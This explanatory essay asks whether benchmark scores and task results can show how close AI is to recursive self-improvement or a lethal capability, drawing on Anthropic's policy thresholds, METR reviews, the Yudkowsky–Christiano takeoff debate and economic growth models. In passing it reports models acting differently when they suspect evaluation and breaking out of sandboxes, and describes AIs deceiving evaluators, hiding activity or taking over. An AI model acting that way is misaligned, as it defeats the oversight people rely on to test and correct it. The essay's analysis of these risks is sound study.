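# Can benchmark and task results show where AI becomes lethal or self-improving?

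## Benchmarks, thresholds and the difference between tracking and locating

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Scores rise as systems grow more capable, so AI companies and outside evaluators also use them to judge how close a system is to a dangerous ability. Most of the attention goes to two abilities, improving AI without human help and killing on a large scale. People who follow these systems closely disagree about whether any score can show how close a system is to either one.

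On 10 November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven research in its written safety policy. The system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks) for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the two documents and found that both can be true, since the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. But Anthropic based the more alarming conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

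### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench is a standard test of software engineering. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes the format: in each task, a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a code change that fixes the bug. The change passes if it passes the project's own tests. Another benchmark, run by Anthropic, is scored by speedup. Each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. If no program can check an answer, evaluators use human graders or another AI model as judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the score.

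Changing the software around a model can also change the model's score, even if the model stays the same. A language model on its own only produces text. Separate software, which evaluators call a scaffold or harness, lets it open files, run commands, read the results and try again.

Mechanical scoring works well for well-specified tasks, where a program or a clear rule can check success. It works badly for judgement tasks, such as choosing a research question, where success depends on taste or expert opinion. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps persist when it has to choose goals. This pattern, in which progress is fast on some tasks and slow on others that people find no harder, is called ragged progress or jaggedness. Mythos 5.2, for example, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30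 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Yet the system card, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", including a habit of overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model given a paper's code and data can reproduce the published results. AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test.

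This matters for safety decisions because evaluators use many capability tests to rule out danger, taking a model's failure to mean that it lacks a dangerous capability. A pass removes that reassurance but does not prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 risk report. Most of its tests of autonomous work had saturated, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

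### Real thresholds and written ones

A threshold is a level of capability beyond which a small further gain has a very large effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with nuclear fission. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron yields, on average, slightly less than one new neutron, but grows exponentially if the average is slightly more than one, even though the individual collisions are no different.

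A policy threshold is a line that a company or government defines in writing, and it may or may not coincide with a real threshold. The one in the opening case comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. As Zinner explains, Anthropic reaches it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what two years would have brought at baseline, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. Double is a round number, and a real threshold could as easily lie at 1.5 or at 5. Companies also change their thresholds. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the test in the March 2025 version was whether a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level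 Anthropic researcher or speed up scaling too much.

The lethal threshold is the capability at which an AI system, alone or in human hands, could cause mass death. Policy thresholds address it indirectly. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for instance, called for new protections once a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. Capability is only part of the risk, and capability benchmarks don't measure the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), separates misuse, which depends on the safeguards that developers build and how they test them, from loss of control, which depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

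### Degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. Writers often use the phrase for much milder cases, so it helps to distinguish three degrees.

In the mildest case, AI assists researchers. People set the goal and check the result, and the system does part of the work, sometimes a very large part. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

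AI can also lead a piece of work under human supervision. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. In one example, an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

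Full self-improvement means AI that builds its successor alone. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet do this without human intervention but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company could reach Anthropic's doubling threshold well before this point, because its pace might double while people still choose every research question.

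Two measures of AI's contribution are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up the improvement of AI. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed about four times the output with Mythos Preview, which the company thought somewhat too high. Zinner notes that in August, Anthropic put the acceleration of its progress at less than a factor of 2. The two figures are compatible because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for training runs and for computers to run them on. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard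 to say exactly how much".

### Tracking and locating

A bookshelf sags a little more with every book. The sag tracks how close the shelf is to breaking, but an owner who measures it to the millimetre still can't tell whether the board will take two more books or forty. To locate the breaking point from the sag, the owner also needs to know how much similar boards sagged before they broke.

A measure tracks a threshold if it rises as the threshold nears. It locates the threshold if it shows how far away the threshold is, accurately enough to be useful. How accurate it must be depends on how fast people can react. In the same post of 30 November, Amodei announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he recommended 60 to 90 days. Delays like these last weeks or months, so an estimate that could be off by two years would hardly help anyone decide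 when to apply them.

Relating a benchmark score to a danger threshold involves three unknowns: how much error the score contains, how the score translates to real capability, and at what level of capability the danger begins.

Some of the error is sampling noise. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour in a real working session, and had various Claude models propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's choice was better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. The standard error of a share *p* across *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is about 4 percentage points here, so a 95% interval around the 64% runs from roughly 56% to 72%. This interval doesn't account for any bias in the judge, or for Anthropic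 having picked moments where the human had chosen poorly.

Measurement error can be large enough to hide whether AI has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold is known exactly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. A policy threshold of twice the earlier rate would fall in the middle of that range.

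Even a perfectly precise score would not settle what the result means outside the test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a variant without the usual refusals had scored within the range tied to one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Models may also behave differently under test than in use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), outputs from the 5.2 models included suspicion of being under evaluation more often than those from any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. Public scores may not cover the strongest systems either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks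 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

The level at which danger begins is the hardest of the three to pin down, because there is no observed failure to measure it from. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that these results did not cross its second biological threshold, CB-2, but reasonably asked what higher number would have. The estimate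 of working days nearly doubled between models, but without a stated trigger, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that increase covered half of the remaining distance to the threshold or a hundredth of it.

### Warning, or direction without distance

A capability index, a measure that comes up often in this dispute, gives each model a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. METR's finding of a doubled pace draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI.

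A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic, time horizons grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

Those who think that scores give usable warning can point to how regular such curves have been. Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including softer ones such as code quality. It extrapolates that models could handle tasks that take a person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. On this view, judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, with scores that show it coming. The warning doesn't have to be exact, because a company can set its policy threshold low enough that models cross it well before they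 become dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The opposing view is that benchmark scores can show that AI is improving but not how close it is to a critical threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* accepts that measured progress looks smooth but denies that this reveals where the thresholds lie. It argues that the missing step might be a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of science, and that intelligence is not yet understood well enough to tell which. Zinner adds that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic accepts part of this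 view, writing that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a dangerous capability would develop in visible stages. If research has to accelerate to 1.2 and then 1.5 times its normal speed before becoming uncontrollable, even a noisy measure taken often enough would give some warning. But if adding one last missing piece makes everything else work at once, scores could look ordinary until very shortly before the capability appears.

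## The argument that smooth progress does not reveal where a threshold lies

The best-known argument that scores show direction without distance comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and Soares is its president. Their argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* has four steps:

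1. A quantity can rise smoothly while its effects jump.
2. Intelligence has produced at least one such jump, between apes and humans.
3. Nobody knows which ingredient caused it.
4. So nobody can examine a present AI system and tell how far it is from a similar jump.

Hardly anyone disputes that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. People disagree about how much a single case from evolution proves, and about whether visible signs would still appear as AI approached a threshold that nobody can calculate.

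### The chain reaction

In a chain reaction, each neutron produces an average of *k* new neutrons, so the number of neutrons changes by a factor of *kⁿ* over *n* generations. In an online debate with Christiano about the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky compared a *k* of 0.999 with one of 1.001 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). These values differ by 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

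This establishes the first step, but smooth measurements made safely below a threshold can sometimes locate it, as they do in a reactor. Suppose an outside source feeds neutrons into a pile of uranium whose *k* is still under 1. Each neutron from the source leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1−*k*) neutrons in all. That comes to 10 neutrons at a *k* of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A physicist can measure this total as the pile grows, plot its reciprocal, and extend the curve to zero, where the reaction becomes self-sustaining.

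The physicist can do this because a theory specifies what to measure and what value it takes at the critical point. AI researchers have no such theory. They have equations for self-improvement that contain a comparable multiplier, but no benchmark measures that multiplier, and no score is known to correspond to a *k* of 1. Yudkowsky remarked that an almost critical pile existed before the first critical one, "one hour earlier". People who knew the theory could use that earlier pile as excellent evidence of how much more uranium was needed, while anyone else would have seen only that it didn't do much.

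Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the comparison fits self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) points out that AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve its own intelligence is already "critical" in some sense. Alexander imagined Elon Musk with an editable brain, who needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The second change might take longer, because he has already used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. The threshold then depends on the balance between these two effects, and researchers would have to measure both to know which is stronger.

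### Apes and humans

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, with no extra human module for engineering, but the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet humans went to the moon. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but brought a much smaller gain in ability. An observer who had tracked neuron counts as far as the chimpanzee would have had no reason to expect a much larger gain from the next quadrupling.

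A modest, gradual change in a brain can have enormous consequences, but the human case doesn't show which change mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it may have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough before the whole worked. They also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some of both from the start. AI might instead be missing long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

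Size alone is a poor guide to where a threshold lies. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is about a 1,200-fold increase, or roughly five quadruplings. The models improved a great deal, but none of those quadruplings changed AI as much as one quadrupling in brain size changed apes. Parameters may be the wrong thing to compare with neurons, or AI may have started from a much lower level, and we can't tell which from one evolutionary example.

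Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, makes the most developed objection to the example in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or building up a culture. Simple changes that would have helped with all three could therefore go unused for a very long time, and progress would look sudden once selection happened to favor them. AI companies do want useful systems, so they are likely to make such changes as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its revenue jumps when it finally opens one, but few companies make that mistake.

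*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates the two claims this objection rests on. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favored cultural ability all along. The second is that AI developers will continually optimize for whatever makes their systems more capable. Neither claim is certain, and the second may overestimate developers, who can want a better system for years without knowing which change would produce one.

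Yudkowsky replied that the example is about which designs are possible, regardless of what is searching for them. Natural selection tuned human ancestors' brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could later build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change to an ape brain must be able to bring in many new skills at once. He granted that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality directly. This is a large concession, because the example was supposed to be evidence about the shape of the curve. Alexander became convinced that nobody should put much weight on the analogy. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* entirely rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI.

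The example does still rule out one comforting belief, that intelligence always pays off in proportion to what goes into it.

### Whether a weaker version comes first

Christiano argues from ordinary engineering that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already be extremely valuable. He forecast that world output, which currently doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If he is right, people will see the change coming and can test systems that are somewhat below human level. But according to Alexander, Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, a sudden leap with little warning.

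Yudkowsky agreed that there will be precursors but denied that their effects have to be proportionate. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year before it. He also gave reasons why economic output might not reveal a dangerous precursor. Regulators can keep a useful system off the market for years. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy. Also, an AI that could hide only 95% of its activity might do nothing suspicious, while one that was sure it could hide everything would act.

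Alexander argued that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who predict a sudden jump. In his analogy, someone who has walked a thousand miles across a gently sloping plateau needs positive evidence before believing that a huge cliff lies just out of sight. Past cliffs make another more believable, but they don't make a record-breaking one the default expectation for the next mile. This is a fair point about how likely a jump is, but it doesn't help someone who already suspects one to estimate how far away it is.

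When pressed for a more specific milestone than economic output, Christiano named the point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research, people and machines together, advance twice as fast. He said the next doubling of speed might then take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Shortages of chips or electricity would presumably interrupt this pattern eventually. Even so, his gradual path could leave only about a year between the first clear sign and a very different world.

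Some of what he expected has happened. In 2021 he predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding very significantly before anything drastic happened. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. This resembles his milestone, although he meant the whole field and METR studied one company.

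None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who had said that primitive systems able to write simple games would come first. The two forecasts predict the same results until the jump. Alexander reports that the two forecasters spent much of their conversation looking for a prediction on which they differed, and eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander couldn't work out how the result would relate to the larger question.

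Visible precursors help only if people recognize them. MIRI's *The Problem* warns that the first AIs to cross a risky threshold, such as noticing that they are in training and plotting to deceive their evaluators, will do it badly, and that observers will then conclude the behavior is harmless. This is a good reply to Christiano because it accepts his claim that a weaker version will come first, but predicts that people will dismiss it.

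By November 2026, Christiano had come to share much of the worry. In lectures that month, he said that much faster gains were likely within a year or two, once AI automates AI research as it already has mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him on a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with material risk even within six to 18 months. He saw October's surge of mathematical results as an alarming warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning followed, though he acknowledged that the field is messier and needs more computing power. In the interview that Mowshowitz summarizes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he doubted that risk assessment and governance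 are mature enough to detect when things begin to go wrong.

The leading gradualist now thinks the signs are urgent and estimates a wide window of six months to three years. The estimate is based on both measured trends and an analogy between mathematics and machine learning.

### A scale without a danger mark

Saying how far AI is from a threshold assumes a scale for measuring its progress. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of AI progress from one year to the next, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested measuring either how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls or how fast the quality of output rises when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

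Some AI safety writers extend this complaint to what they call "AI IQ", the idea that AI progresses along a single scale from cat-level to dog-level to human-level, and that everyone will become alarmed when it reaches a certain level. A single number is informative for humans because people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at arithmetic. Psychologists call the factor behind such correlations *g*. According to these critics, nobody has found an equivalent for AI that would let a researcher test a few skills and predict the rest. AI abilities have also arrived in an order that seems wrong to us. Computers mastered chess, once thought a pinnacle of thinking, long before they could hold a conversation, and later models wrote rhyming poetry while failing to count the letters in a word.

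The complaint about order is sound, but researchers can test the claim that AI has no common factor at all by looking at the correlations between benchmark scores. Even if a common factor exists, it would supply an axis for the graph without showing where on that axis a system becomes dangerous.

When an AI's skills are uneven, it is also hard to know how much adding a missing skill would improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that is excellent at programming but poor at long-term memory shouldn't reassure developers, because it could make a large practical jump once it gains the last skill it lacks. They don't show that memory, or any other gap, is the last one. A system may have several gaps, and closing one might only reveal another.

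In the comments on Alexander's post, Matthew Barnett showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Gwern replied that nobody can tell from a given perplexity value that a model will be useful there and a toy slightly above it. Alexander illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model whose perplexity falls by one point a year. The model is useless at 80 and can take over the world at 79. Although the decline is perfectly regular, nobody could have picked out 79 in advance.

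Yudkowsky added that someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets, and noted where on the smooth curves the important jumps fell, could have used the curves to predict those jumps. The shelf owner from the previous section likewise needs to have seen other boards break. We have no other cases of AI development to learn from.

Christiano called this line of objection "totally bogus". He said that if perplexity is the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should propose another, and that he himself was willing to predict gradual change in jobs done, money earned or any current benchmark. That is a reasonable challenge to the claim that everything important changes suddenly. But these predictions would only add more smooth curves, and a curve of AI revenue doesn't show where AI becomes dangerous either.

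### Horses and chess

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, gives two examples of steady improvement with abrupt replacement. In one, people invented steam engines around 1700 and improved engines for the next two centuries, but for most of that time engines did not replace horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, about 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

Chess computers have gained roughly 50 points a year since 1985 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By Jones's figures, a grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90%. The Elo formula shows why a steady climb can do this. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

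1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player rated 382 points above an opponent has an expected score of 90%, and a player rated 382 points below has one of 10%. An engine therefore has to gain about 764 points to go from 10% to 90%. At 50 points a year this would take about 15 years, so either engines gained faster than usual in Jones's ten years or his figures are rough. In both cases, the engine's rating rises roughly in a straight line while its opponent goes from being very likely to win to being very likely to lose.

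People often cite chess to show that danger could arrive suddenly, and it does support that view, but anyone could have located the chess threshold years ahead. Humans and chess programs had played each other, so both had ratings on one scale, and a forecaster only had to extend the programs' trend line to the best human's rating. When engines were replacing horses, a farmer could at least compare the cost of doing the same work with each. A company that wants to know when an AI could overpower human institutions has no rating for those institutions, and it can't run the repeated contests needed to produce one.

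AI improved even faster at Go. MIRI writes that within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. It adds that AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game from nothing and far surpassed every human in three days. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky makes too much of such cases. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked what a graph of chess-engine quality over time would look like and whether the arrival of neural networks would even stand out on it.

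He explains the surprise in Go by noting that few people had invested seriously in computer Go before DeepMind did, which left a lot of easy progress for one well-funded team to make. He expects far fewer surprises of this kind in a field where companies already spend as much as they can. This argument has grown stronger since 2021, because spending on AI has risen enormously. However, it applies only to progress that money can buy, and more spending may not produce a research idea that nobody has had yet.

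### A threshold could also be far away

If nobody knows where the threshold is, it may be distant. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and allow for a decade of further science. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks the evidence favors a longer wait. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data.

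In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that his median date for an AI able to take over AI research has moved from about 2030 to 2027. The largest reason for the group's new forecasts was METR's report on Anthropic. If one report can change a careful forecaster's date by three years, the earlier evidence was not enough to place that threshold to within three years. The new estimate may be better, but nothing has confirmed it yet.

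Yudkowsky and Soares argue against waiting to act, even if the threshold may be distant. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they were halfway to the moon. The first half of that journey took millions of years, they write, and the second half took two days. They think acting too late would be much worse than acting too early.

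That may be right, but it would have been equally right in 2010, when AI was far weaker and people knew no more about where the threshold was. An argument from ignorance alone would justify the same alarm every year. To explain why 2026 deserves more alarm than 2010, Yudkowsky and Soares have to point to how much AI has improved, and benchmark scores are a large part of the evidence for that, even if they don't show where the threshold is.

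Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AIs weak enough to study safely from the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return, and they doubt that safety methods developed on the weak ones will work on the strong ones. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide, and he calls a discontinuity of that kind "far from certain". Without one, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus also expects job losses, scams and other visible harms along the way, which might push governments to act. His objection weakens the case against gradual safety work, but a point of no return remains possible, since even steady progress would at some stage produce a first system that people could not stop.

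Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction doesn't depend on the threshold argument. It requires AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humanity, whether quickly or slowly. Their main claim could therefore still be true if the ape comparison fails and Christiano is right about precursors. Even if the threshold argument is correct, they still have to show that such an AI would have harmful goals and would win. Thresholds matter to them because a jump would leave people less time to react.

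## What models of self-improvement say would have to be measured

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply. Several groups have now written equations for the process. These show what an outsider would need to know to tell how close an explosion is, and benchmark scores provide very little of that information.

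Self-improvement is a loop in which AI does research that produces better training methods, code and data, and these produce better AI, which does more of the research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort than the last.

In the simplest model, progress adds up like neutrons in a pile of uranium. One unit of progress makes AI good enough at research to find *k* more units, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1−*k*), which is 5 units when *k* is 0.8 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A measurement of 0.9 that could be off by 0.1 in either direction is therefore consistent with anything from 5 units to unlimited progress.

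The first few rounds don't help much in estimating *k*. After three terms, the sum is 2.7 if *k* is 0.9, 3.0 if it is 1, and 3.3 if it is 1.1. After ten terms, the sums are 6.5, 10 and 15.9. The cases are easy to tell apart by then, but a warning would have to come while the sums still differed by about 10%, and bigger research budgets could easily cause a difference of that size.

### Returns to research

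Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the returns on reinvesting intelligence as the key issue. Economists usually study those returns with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing can achieve. *Ȧ* is how fast *A* rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is the productivity of that labour. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, the percentage growth of *A* slows over time.

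AI changes this because better software adds research labour. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the step in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). (Forethought is a research nonprofit.) Once AI can do research as well as people can, the labour available is *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power that a company devotes to research. Putting this in place of *L* gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

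Growth now accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, even if the company buys no more chips. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort, and its threshold is 1. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. More efficient AI adds research effort, so each doubling of effort leads to more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling leads to only 0.8 of another, and growth slows.

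Over a period of steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from history. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. The main input is how fast the computing needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen, so the benchmark serves only as a fixed mark.

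In 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with *r* somewhere between 1 and 4. A second simulation study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took its estimate from computer vision. Erdil and colleagues used computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill looked at both vision and language models. Tadepalli compares the results:

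| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate what would happen if AI research were fully automated, *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress. The pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI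 and Anthropic.

But there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. Just one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1, and it barely does. The published figures Tadepalli pools are consistent with efficiency growing anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, because it ignores computing and counts staff who do no research. And improving a chess program may have little in common with improving a frontier language model.

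The historical evidence also comes from human researchers, and AI may run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a direct reason not to assume that an automated researcher has the same *r* as a human one.

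### Work that AI does not speed up

The growth model above assumes that AI can do all of the research. While people still do part of it, that part limits the whole. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1−*s*) + *s*/*m*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work (*s* = 0.8) 10 times faster (*m* = 10), the whole process runs 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the whole process would run only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

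Suppose a new model does the same 80% of the work another ten times faster, so that *m* is 100. The overall speedup rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. If the model is no faster but can do 90% of the work, the speedup rises to 5.3. A speed benchmark would show a tenfold gain for the first model and might show none for the second. As a rough estimate from the same formula, an AI that speeds up its own share of the work tenfold has to cover about 56% of the work to double the pace of research, the level at which Anthropic sets its policy threshold.

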